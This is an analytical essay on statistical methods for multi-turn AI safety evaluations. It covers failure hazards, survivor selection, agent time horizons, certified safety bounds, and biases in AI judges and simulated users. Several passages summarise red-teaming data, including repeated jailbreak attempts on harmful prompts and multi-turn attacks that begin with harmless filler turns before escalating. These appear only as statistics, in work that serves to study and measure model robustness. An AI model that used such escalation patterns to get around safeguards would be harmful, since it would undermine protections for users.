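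Some scores intended to reward recovery hardly do so. *Firm or Fickle?* lets conversations continue after a wrong answer and gives each correct answer a weight, which is multiplied by a constant below 1/2 at every round. With a constant of 0.4, a model that answers incorrectly only at the first of seven rounds scores 1.27, while a model that is correct initially and at round 1 but wrong at all six later rounds scores 1.40. For any constant below 1/2, the higher score goes to the conversation that is correct at the first point where the two differ, so recovery affects the ranking only when all earlier answers are equally correct.

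Evaluators who care about recovery should let conversations continue after a failure and estimate the transition probabilities from acceptable replies to failures and back.

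## Does the risk of failure change as a conversation goes on?

A falling hazard doesn't show that any conversation has become safer. Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 conversations, half with a constant hazard of 2% per turn and half with a constant hazard of 30%. The pooled hazard drops from 16% at turn 1 to 3.3% at turn 10:

| Turn | Low-risk conversations at risk | High-risk conversations at risk | Pooled hazard |
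|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 16% |
| 2 | 490 | 350 | 13.7% |
| 5 | 461 | 120 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 417 | 20 | 3.3% |

The high-risk conversations mostly fail early. They make up half of the conversations at turn 1 but only 5% of those still at risk at turn 10, so the hazards at later turns mainly reflect the low-risk conversations.

### Why per-turn rates don't multiply

In this example, 42% of conversations get through ten turns without a failure, which is the average of 0.98¹⁰ (82%) and 0.7¹⁰ (3%). The Kaplan–Meier estimate gives this figure, but raising the share of acceptable replies at one turn to the power of the number of turns does not. The share at turn 1 is 84%, and 0.84¹⁰ is only 17.5%. If hazards are constant but differ between conversations, this method always predicts too many failures, because the average of the tenth powers is larger than the tenth power of the average.

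The shortcut can also predict too few failures. If the hazard is 5% for the first five turns and 20% for the next five, the shortcut predicts that 60% of conversations will get through ten turns without failing, when only 25% will. Multiplying an average therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the failure rate.

Repeated attacks on the same prompt show the effect of survivor selection in real data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed attempts to make versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 comply with 159 harmful prompts. Because the attempts were independent, the chance that a model had resisted every attempt on a given prompt shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. For most models, though, the average over prompts shrank much more slowly, following a power law, because a few prompts had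 a tiny chance of success per attempt. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt eventually succeeded against it, so no highly resistant prompts remained to slow the fall in the average.

The difference can be large. If each prompt's chance of success per attempt is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, all n attempts will fail for 1/(n + 1) of prompts. For nine attempts, that is 10% of prompts. If every prompt had the average chance of 50%, all nine attempts would fail for only 0.2% of them.

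### Frailty, and what a single run can't identify

Survival analysts describe these lasting differences with a frailty, an unobserved multiplier on a conversation's hazard. Let Z be the frailty of a conversation, and let H₀(t) be the baseline hazard accumulated up to turn t. The conversation gets through turn t without a failure with probability

exp(−Z × H₀(t))

The pooled survival curve, S(t), is the average of this probability over all conversations. In the example, H₀(t) is t, and Z is 0.020 for low-risk conversations and 0.357 for high-risk ones. In continuous time, the pooled hazard equals the baseline hazard multiplied by the average frailty of the conversations that have not yet failed. That average can only decrease, because conversations with higher frailty tend to fail sooner.

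If an evaluator runs each scenario once, the failure times reveal S(t) and nothing else about the hazards. At least three explanations produce exactly the same curve as the example:

- There are two kinds of scenario, with constant hazards of 2% and 30%.
- All conversations are alike, and the hazard of each one falls from 16% to 3.3%.
- Each scenario has a fixed breaking point. The model always fails at turn 1 in 16% of scenarios, always at turn 2 in another 11.5%, and so on, and it gets through all ten turns in 42%.

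Under the last explanation, a scenario that fails has a hazard of zero until its breaking point and 100% at that point, the sharpest possible rise. More scenarios would make the curve more precise but would not help distinguish between constant, falling and rising hazards.

### What repeated runs add

Running each scenario twice separates the three explanations, provided that the risk belongs to the scenario:

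| Explanation | One run survives 10 turns | Two runs both survive 5 turns | Two runs both survive 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of scenario, constant hazards | 42% | 42% | 33% |
| All alike, falling hazard | 42% | 29% | 18% |
| Fixed breaking points | 42% | 54% | 42% |

With a constant hazard, two five-turn runs are as risky as one ten-turn run. If the hazard falls as the conversation goes on, the two short runs are riskier because both include the riskier opening turns, and if it rises, they are safer. With 100 scenarios run twice each, the standard error of the gap between 33% and 18% would be about 2 percentage points.

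Zhao derives a general version of this comparison. Suppose the accumulated hazard grows as the k-th power of time, so that the hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Then

probability that two runs both survive to t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

Two runs of equal length accumulate twice the hazard of one. A single run must be 2^(1/k) times as long as either of them to accumulate as much. That factor is 4 when k is 0.5, 2 when k is 1, and about 1.4 when k is 2. Even without the power law, the single run must be at least twice as long if the average hazard per unit of time never rises.

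This method assumes that runs of the same scenario are independent apart from their shared difficulty. If runs agree for other reasons, such as a shared server fault or nearly deterministic sampling, the hazard appears to rise.

Differences that arise within a run cause the opposite error. Suppose every scenario is the same, but in half the runs the simulated user happens to start with a persuasive argument, which raises the hazard from 2% to 30%. Two runs would both survive ten turns only 18% of the time. The analyst would infer a falling hazard, even though the hazard was constant in every run.

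### The same question about agents and long tasks

Researchers have debated this question in detail for AI agents on long tasks. METR, a research organisation, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes with 50% probability, measured by how long a human would need.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant hazard of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. The 50% time horizon would then be a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. The time horizon for 80% success would be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the one for 50%. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes for 80% and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many steps,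 and that failing any one of them can ruin the attempt.

Gus Hamilton then fitted Weibull curves, exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), which allow the hazard to rise or fall. The estimates of k were below 1 for every agent, with most near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this as evidence against a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). He also noted that the Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve fit the data about equally well but give time horizons for 99% success that differ by a factor of 20.

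However, a footnote in Ord's 2025 paper had already given another explanation. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the pooled hazard will seem to decline even if the hazard is constant within every task. Zhao proved this for Weibull survival curves. Suppose each task has survival exp(−Z × (t/s)ᵏ), where Z varies between tasks. For any κ no larger than k, there is a distribution of Z that makes the average over tasks exactly exp(−(t/s)^κ), a Weibull curve with shape κ. A fitted shape of 0.6 therefore shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. In one simulation with a constant hazard within tasks, Zhao's Weibull fit to the pooled data gave a shape of 0.53.

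The lower bound depends on difficulty having the same distribution for short and long tasks. The curves Hamilton fitted can't establish his conclusion, but the result doesn't show that it's false.

Tasks seem to differ a lot. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% predicted under independence. Zhao applied the repeated-runs identity to METR's data and found no agent for which the 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1. In the older of two data releases, the intervals for all five leading agents, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, lay entirely above 1 in the main analysis, which would mean a rising hazard.

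That second finding is fragile. In the newer release, nine of ten leading agents had intervals above 1 in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that humans had been timed on. The finding also depends on an assumption that Zhao's experiments contradict.

### The prefix assumption and four experiments

METR's data contain one outcome per run, success or failure at the end of the task. To estimate hazards within a task from these data, an analyst has to assume that the first 30 minutes of a one-hour task are as hard as a 30-minute task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. If longer tasks are harder from the start, success falls faster with length, and the analyst may mistake this for a hazard that rises during the task. Zhao proves that if end-of-task results are compatible with the assumption, no analysis of those results can show that it is false. To test it, the evaluator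 has to record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

Zhao did this in four preregistered experiments, but did not deposit the dated plans with an external registry. At each step, the models had to multiply the previous number by one coefficient and add another. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version. Each experiment used 100 new problems and ran each one eight times at each length. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

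| Experiment | Lengths compared | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Breakdown of causes, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
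| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

The prefix assumption therefore failed every time. In the replication with recommended settings, Qwen3-8B's failure rate over steps 19–24 was 1.8% when those steps ended the task and 13.4% when the task continued past them.

The drop in accuracy seems to have come mainly from the longer lists of coefficients in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, lengthening the lists while still asking for 24 steps lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, although it added only 144 tokens. Asking for more steps from the same lists lowered it by 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. An extra instruction in some versions seemed to raise accuracy by 3.3 points, so the total drop was only 9.5 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the drop, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect. Some of that effect may come from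 the 69 of 800 long runs that gave no readable answer. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the total drop would be at least 22.8 points.

The checkpoints also make it possible to test whether the hazard rose within the long tasks, without the prefix assumption. If no problem's average hazard rose, runs would get through all 48 steps at least as often as two runs of the same problem both got through the first 24. In the pilot, runs got through all 48 steps 49.5 percentage points less often than that. For gpt-oss-20b, the shortfall at 96 steps was 13.2 points. So the hazard must have risen within the task for at least some problems. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25–48 as a new task with the correct starting value, its failure rate returned to about the level of the first 24 steps.

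The experiments used small open models doing arithmetic, so the effect sizes probably don't apply to other tasks. Even so, the results are a reason to test the prefix assumption in other settings before relying on it.

### From task length to turn number

Survivor selection works the same way for turns as for minutes, and running each conversation once is no more informative about the hazard than running each task once. But an evaluator who scores every turn can estimate the hazards at turns 2 and 8 from the same conversations, whereas METR has to compare short tasks with different, longer ones. Li, Krishnan and Padman, for example, followed models through eight rounds of challenges. Within a single evaluation, turn-level scores therefore don't need the prefix assumption.

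An evaluator who compares tests with different turn limits makes the same assumption. A simulated attacker that knows it has 20 turns may spend the first ten building trust, so failures could be less likely in those turns than in a ten-turn test. The evaluator can check this by running the same scenarios under both limits and comparing failures in the first ten turns.

Each minute or turn does not necessarily add the same amount of risk. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian estimated how a task's difficulty for AI increases with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steeply. An analyst who treated time as exposure would conclude that agents face almost no risk from minute 2 to minute 30. Similarly, if a script makes its most harmful request at turn 8, the hazard will probably jump at that turn because of the request rather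 than the conversation's length. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can make the same request after different numbers of earlier turns.

### Bounding a whole conversation from single turns

Safety researchers would like to guarantee that a model stays safe for a whole conversation by testing one turn at a time. They can do this by multiplying worst-case probabilities of a safe reply, but not average ones. If the probability of a safe reply is at least p after every possible safe history and against every permitted user message, the model stays safe for n turns with probability at least pⁿ. This holds however the turns depend on one another, because p applies to each turn given everything before it.

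Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* that the resulting guarantee, pⁿ, weakens quickly. With p = 0.95, it is 60% for 10 turns and 36% for 20. They try to improve it in two ways. First, they sort conversation states into clusters, estimate a worst-case rate for each cluster and for moves between clusters, and multiply the rates along the most dangerous path. Second, they use "safety persistence", the probability β that a reply is safe and also keeps the conversation far enough from unsafe territory. They prove that the model stays safe for n turns with probability at least βⁿ, which they say improves on pⁿ when β is larger than p.

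But β can't be larger than p, because β is the worst-case probability of a reply that is safe and also keeps its distance, while p is the worst-case probability of a safe reply. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the reported β is 0.79 and the reported p is 0.78. This is possible only because the estimates aren't true worst cases. Liu and colleagues estimate β from the share of successes in 100 sampled situations per cluster. They allow for sampling error, but a confidence interval for an average gives little information about a rare situation in which the model always fails, and an adaptive attacker would look for that situation.

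The published bounds for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an old model, are well below the safety observed when a script escalated towards a harmful request:

| Turns | Bound from pⁿ | Improved bound | Conversations observed to stay safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 36% | 55% |
| 10 | 8% | 13% | 38% |
| 15 | 2% | 5% | 28% |
| 20 | 1% | 2% | 22% |

Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the bounds hold in practice. This is a weak test because the bounds are meant to cover the worst permitted attack, while the last column is an average over 100 scripted attacks. The formal guarantee also covers only small edits to a reference message, of up to five characters in the main experiments, but real attackers can rewrite the whole message.

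The longer attacks begin with harmless filler turns and escalate only afterwards, so the first five turns of a ten-turn attack don't resemble the five-turn attack. The prefix assumption therefore fails by design, and the last column can't be read as a falling hazard, with 45%, 31%, 26% and 21% of conversations failing in successive blocks of five turns.

The share of conversations with at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the failure rates at each turn. This simpler bound doesn't require independence or a worst case. If 0.5% of replies fail at each of ten turns, at most 5% of conversations contain a failure. At the running example's 10% failure rate, the limit is 100%, which is useless. The rates also have to be measured at each turn of real conversations, since tests without a history may miss failures that appear only later.

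*TRACE* (Li, Li et al., 2026) examines whether training on single-turn examples can close that gap. It proves that good results on those examples alone do not usefully limit the risk in conversations. It also gives the correct form of the compounding argument, which is that if the hazard is at least h at every turn, at least 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ of conversations will contain a failure by turn n. In the two-group example, the lowest pooled hazard in ten turns is 3.3%, so at least 28% of conversations must fail by turn 10. The true figure is 58%, and compounding the 16% hazard from turn 1 would give 83%.

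Their upper limit on risk requires assumptions about how well training transfers to conversations. Suppose the training examples cover situations that account for 80% of the original model's risk, and training cuts the risk tenfold on those examples. Suppose also that, for both models, the risk in a conversation can differ from the risk in the matching example by a factor of 1.5. The limit is then 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 1.5²/10) = 38% of the original risk, plus any new risk in situations that the examples don't cover. The guaranteed reduction disappears if the factor reaches √10, or about 3.2. The formula also measures the original model's risk on conversations with the trained model, so the result doesn't prove that the trained model is safer than the original was in its own conversations. In tests on five open-weight models, seven kinds of multi-turn attack still succeeded 29% of the time on average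 after training, compared with 53% for earlier methods.

An evaluator can avoid these assumptions by sampling whole conversations. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025) defines a probability distribution over sequences of user messages, using a Markov process that moves between messages with related meanings. It calculates a confidence interval for the probability that a conversation drawn from this distribution produces a catastrophic reply. Dependence between turns doesn't invalidate the interval, because each conversation counts as one observation. The interval applies only to the chosen distribution, so an attacker who picks unusual sequences could succeed far more often than its upper limit.

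## What do errors by judges and simulated users do to the estimates?

Suppose a model gives only safe replies in a set of 20-turn conversations, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the turns. If these errors are independent, about 33% of the conversations (1 − 0.98²⁰) contain at least one flag and count as failures in a first-failure analysis. If the judge instead wrongly flags every turn in 2% of the conversations, only 2% count as failures.

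### False alarms and missed failures

The judge is right about 98% of turns in both cases, but the other estimates differ:

| Entirely safe 20-turn conversations | Independent errors | Errors in the same 2% of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent failure rate per turn | 2% | 2% |
| Apparent survival to turns 1, 10 and 20 | 98%, 82%, 67% | 98%, 98%, 98% |
| Transition probability from flag to flag | 2% | 100% |
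| Transition probability from no flag to flag | 2% | 0% |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation over all pairs of turns | 0 | 1 |

Errors that occur independently at each turn look like a constant hazard. Errors that persist through a conversation look like a small group of very risky conversations, a pattern that an autocorrelation computed within conversations would miss.

Independent false alarms also make models look more alike. With a 2% false-alarm rate per turn, the judge would flag about 37% of 20-turn conversations from a model that truly fails in 5% of them, and about 40% from a model that truly fails in 10%. The same rate would reduce the hazard ratio between models with true hazards of 1% and 2% per turn from 2 to about 1.3. *Mitigation of biases in estimating hazard ratios* describes this problem in influenza vaccine studies, where follow-up ends at the first recorded infection even if the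 record is wrong.

Combining several checks also raises the false-alarm rate. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) records a broad failure whenever any of several narrower checks detects a failure. If eight checks each had a 2% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, the combined check would wrongly flag about 15% of acceptable cases.

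Missed failures distort a first-failure analysis less when failures last several turns. A judge that catches 80% of failing turns misses a one-turn failure 20% of the time. If its misses are independent, it misses all three turns of a three-turn failure only 0.8% of the time, though it may record the failure a turn or two late.

When a model does fail, false alarms and misses can cancel in the failure rate but not in the dependence. In the running example, 10% of turns fail and scores in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3. Suppose the judge flags 80% of failures (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of acceptable replies unflagged (its specificity), with independent errors. The apparent failure rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 9.8%, which is almost right. The correlation is

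true correlation × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² × p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q))

where p is the true failure rate and q the apparent one. This gives 0.19 instead of 0.30. The transition probability from failure to failure drops from 37% to 27%.

### Judges that see earlier labels

A judge can also create dependence between labels that isn't in the replies. Suppose it flags 2% of acceptable replies after an unflagged turn and 12% after a flagged one. The labels then have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.10 even if every reply is acceptable.

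Judges that are shown an earlier verdict can shift their own verdicts towards it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. Seven of the models gave lower scores on average when told that the answer was a revision and had previously scored below 4. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The previous scores were always low, so this result alone could mean that the models judge resubmitted work more strictly. But in a classification task with human labels, showing a wrong label also changed 10.18% of correct judgements to that label.

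*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how a judge's history affects its answers. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly the same answer. The history shifted answers by about 5 percentage points on average, and by no more after 50 questions than after 5. Temkit reports that the shift was towards the earlier answers. However, the paper's formula gives such shifts a positive score, and the average score was −0.054, so the direction is less certain than the size.

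Judges can also be biased against repeating their previous verdict. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three models the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals after a rejection and 66.6% after an acceptance. Up to about 3.4 points of this gap could arise because each batch contains the same proposals, so the ones left after a good one is accepted are slightly weaker on average. In a mixed model that accounted for each proposal's quality, all three judges were still less likely to accept a proposal if they had accepted the previous one.

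In the same mixed model, judges were stricter in some batches than in others. For GPT-5.4-mini, the batch effects had a standard deviation of 1.08 on the log-odds scale. A proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in a typical batch would have a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter. If a judge labels each conversation in a single call, similar variation would look like heterogeneity between conversations.

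Accuracy checks can miss these effects. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small open-weight models grade the same 2,000 items in different random batches of 25. Regrouping changed 11–22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' answers, but AUROC, a standard measure of agreement with human labels, stayed within 0.033 of its value when items were graded one at a time. Replacing the judge's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9–26%. On an easier task, star ratings for reviews, regrouping changed less than 4% of decisions.

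These results matter for Schessl's labels because the judge labelled up to 30 turns per call. An evaluator can avoid the influence of earlier labels by using a separate call for each turn. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), for example, the judge reads the transcript up to a given turn and labels only the reply at that turn. The earlier text can still influence the label, but removing it could make some replies impossible to judge.

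Human labels can have the same problem. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective ones.

### Checking and correcting the labels

**Blind relabelling.** The evaluator removes the labels from a sample of neighbouring turns and has the judge relabel them one at a time in random order, with the conversation text needed to understand each turn. If the lag-1 autocorrelation falls, for example from 0.35 to 0.20, the original labelling procedure probably created some of the persistence. If it doesn't change, the persistence could still come from errors triggered by the text, such as a judge mistaking a fictional character's threats for real ones at every turn.

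Repeating some items without telling annotators shows how much their labels change by chance. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled phrases from research papers in random order, with 80 hidden repeats. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of the repeats, and the other for 67. For one annotator, the share of phrases labelled "annoying" rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. If the phrases had been turns labelled in chronological order, this drift could have looked like a change in the model.

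In **two-stage human validation**, people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged turns. In the running example, the judge flags 196 of 2,000 turns. Suppose people check 98 of these and confirm 80 failures, then check 451 of the 1,804 unflagged turns and find 10 failures. The estimated number of failures is 196 × 80/98 + 1,804 × 10/451 = 160 + 40 = 200, or 10%. Checking only flagged turns would give 8%, because it corrects for false alarms but not for failures the judge missed.

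Labels on separate turns can't show whether a judge's errors persist through a conversation, so people should also label some whole conversations, including ones the judge never flagged. The evaluator should let conversations continue after a flag, because stopping at a false alarm censors the time of the first real failure. Treating that censoring as harmless is risky because judges probably flag borderline replies more often.

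**Misclassification models.** These use the judge's sensitivity and specificity to correct the estimates. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language model judges, is

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example this gives (0.098 + 0.98 − 1)/0.78 = 10%. Persistent errors don't bias this estimate if the sensitivity and specificity are right, but to estimate its standard error, the analyst should resample whole conversations in both the evaluation and the human-labelled set.

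*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that judging more turns can't remove the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If people checked 200 independent acceptable replies to estimate the 98% specificity, the uncertainty in that estimate alone would add a standard error of 1.1 percentage points to the corrected failure rate. The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

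According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), evaluators can reuse a set of human labels for another model only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Evaluators should also check that both stay the same across turns. If specificity falls from 99% at turn 1 to 95% at turn 20, the failure rate of a model that never fails will appear to rise from 1% to 5%.

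A hidden Markov model can estimate transitions between true outcomes by treating those outcomes as hidden states and the judge's labels as observations. *A Bayesian Approach to Multi-State Hidden Markov Models* (2018) describes earlier medical research that used this approach for misdiagnosed stages of disease. The standard version assumes that the judge's errors are independent given the true states, so if the judge tends to repeat its errors across turns, the method would attribute the resulting persistence to the evaluated model.

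For first failures, *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification* adds sensitivity and specificity to a discrete-time hazard model. If the true failure comes at turn 4 and the first flag at turn 6, the judge has made three correct negative labels, two misses and one correct flag. With the error rates above, the probability of those labels given a failure at turn 4 is 0.98³ × 0.2² × 0.8 = 3%. The hazard model adds up such probabilities over all possible failure times. It was designed for Alzheimer's disease, which doesn't go away, so it doesn't suit a language model that fails at turn 4 and recovers at turn 5.

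| Method | What it corrects or reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind relabelling in random order | Persistence from earlier labels, and drift over time | Errors that the text triggers every time |
| Human checks of flagged and unflagged turns | False alarms and misses in the failure rate | Persistence of errors, unless people label whole conversations |
| Rogan–Gladen estimator | Bias in the failure rate per turn | Bias in transitions and survival |
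| Hidden Markov model | Bias in transitions from independent errors | Persistence created by the judge |
| Adjusted hazard model | Bias in first-failure times from independent errors | Recovery after a failure, and persistent errors |

Adding judges helps only if they make different errors. If three judges each have an independent false-alarm rate of 2%, a majority vote lowers the rate to 0.12%, but if they all make the same errors, the rate stays at 2%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives shared training data, architectures and prompts as reasons to expect correlated errors.

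### A thousand conversations with one simulated user

Conversations with the same simulated user form a cluster, because that user's habits of phrasing, patience and persuasion affect them all. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of simulator changes success rates on τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate on 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

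After allowing for variation between runs, these figures suggest that success rates have a standard deviation between simulators of just under 4 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it comes from only four simulators, but it is enough to show the problem with relying on one. Ignoring differences between tasks, 1,000 conversations with one simulator give a standard error of 1.4 points for the success rate with that simulator, but 4.0 points for the success rate with simulators in general. About 130 conversations, each with a different simulator, would estimate the general rate equally well. Spreading the 1,000 conversations over ten simulators would reduce the standard error for the general rate to 1.9 points.

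In the mixed models described earlier, the extra term is `(1 | simulator)`, or `(1 + model | simulator)` if the difference between two evaluated models may depend on the simulator. With only three or four simulators, the variance estimate is unreliable, and the evaluator should report each simulator's results separately. Prompts and personas can also vary, so the evaluator should sample them too, although ten personas played by the same language model still share that model's tendencies.

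### How simulated users differ from people

Sampling more simulators doesn't reduce errors that they all share. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-Bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave higher success rates, up to 77.8%, but the four models specially trained to imitate users or people gave lower ones.

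The simulators were also more polite than people and gave more information at once. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small test, a prompt based on these findings made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

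Seshadri and colleagues found that the gap between success with simulated users and success with people depends on the task and the user. On 18 tasks chosen to cover six levels of difficulty, success averaged 45.2% with people in the United States, compared with 50% in the simulated runs used to choose the tasks. The absolute gap averaged 15.1 points across difficulty levels, which is larger than the overall difference because gaps in opposite directions partly cancelled. Success was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

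Some of the 15.1-point gap is probably a statistical artefact, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by their success in five simulated runs and apparently used those same runs for the comparison. A task with a 20% chance of success fails all five runs 33% of the time, so even new simulated runs would probably sometimes succeed on the "hardest" tasks. The comparison between dialects doesn't have this problem.

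A judge's rating of realism can't replace a comparison with people. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge gave simulated users an average score of 0.851, compared with 0.772 for the users in reference dialogues. The paper attributes much of the gap to longer dialogues and differences in style, and warns against concluding that the simulators are more human.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same. Safety evaluations need their own comparisons of simulated and human users, since both studies cover customer service. A polite simulator may make an agent's task easier, but one instructed to object for 25 turns may put more pressure on a model than most people would.

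### A survey of 55 papers

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined how 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported agreement between judges. Of these, 26 (47%) reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance, such as kappa. Raw agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. If 10% of turns fail, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect judge on 90% of turns, but its kappa is 0.

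The count of 26 is fairly reliable, since Caban and three language models largely agreed on which statistic each paper reported (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.834). The broader claim that about 80% of the papers had missing, unsuitable or incomplete statistics is less reliable, since the four raters' figures ranged from 60.7% to 84.4% and alpha was only 0.549.

Neither figure estimates how common the problem is in the field, because Caban chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure. Five of the 55 papers collected no ratings of their own. All five appear to be among the 26, so leaving them out would give 21 of 50 (42%). The 26 also include benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which scores code by running tests and so has no judge whose agreement could be measured.

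Caban also proposes that the validity of an evaluation is at most V₁ × V₂ × V₃, where V₁ is the validity of the tasks, V₂ the agreement between outcomes with simulated users and outcomes with real users, and V₃ the agreement between judges. With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the limit would be 0.42. Caban calls this a conceptual bound and does not claim to have proved it.

The product of the three factors is a useful reminder that errors can accumulate, but its value has no clear meaning. The factors are a distance between distributions, an intraclass correlation and an agreement coefficient, and their product isn't a quantity that an evaluator could measure independently. Errors can also cancel, for example when a lenient judge offsets an unusually demanding simulator.

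Caban could not calculate the product for any of five benchmark configurations, because V₃ was undefined or unpublished. The other values are approximate. For τ-Bench's retail tasks, V₁ comes from a flaw in the benchmark's airline tasks, and V₂ comes from the calibration gaps in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

Even a good estimate of V₃ would leave out how errors are distributed over turns. The judge in the running example has a kappa of 0.79, above the 0.70 that Caban proposes for safety scoring. Its false alarms could still affect either 2% or 33% of safe 20-turn conversations, depending on how they are distributed over turns. An evaluator can estimate the effect more directly by simulating conversations with known failures, adding errors with the measured rates and persistence, and comparing the resulting estimates with the true values.

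## What have multi-turn safety studies got wrong?

Multi-turn studies have had problems besides errors from judges and simulated users. Researchers have treated related responses as independent and compared the failure rate over many chances to fail with the rate over one. They have also attributed an effect to how late a turn comes when it may result from what the user says in that turn. Better standard errors fix only the first of these three problems.

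### How many studies ignore dependence?

In September 2026, Schessl searched three collections of research papers, including all 69,717 entries since 2020 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for language processing. The search found 443 records that mention conversations, turn-level measurement and evaluation. A program scanned the full text of 256 of these and flagged the 208 in which words about turns appeared within 300 characters of words about statistical tests. It found terms about dependence in ten of the 208. Schessl checked those ten by hand and identified two outside studies that handle dependence statistically.

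The screen can't establish that 99% of such studies ignore dependence, as two out of 208 would suggest. A flag means only that certain words appeared close together, and Schessl did not check most of the flagged papers by hand for a pooled test. The program could also miss a study that averaged its scores by conversation without using any of the listed terms. The 443 records have only 302 distinct titles, so some papers appear more than once.

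In a separate audit of 30 papers, Schessl found that 20 reported only average scores or benchmark accuracies, with no turn-level tests. Of the other ten, five pooled turns without correcting for dependence, four partially corrected for it, and one averaged by person before testing. Schessl chose the papers for convenience, so five in ten isn't an estimate of how common uncorrected pooling is.

One of the five, a 2023 model of user satisfaction called ASAP, includes the influence of earlier turns, but its evaluation uses a t-test that treats the turns as independent. Accounting for dependence doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. The survival analysis by Li, Krishnan and Padman is one of the two studies that passed the screen, but its claim that topic drift protects a conversation has other problems.

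### The 15,345 responses in SycEval

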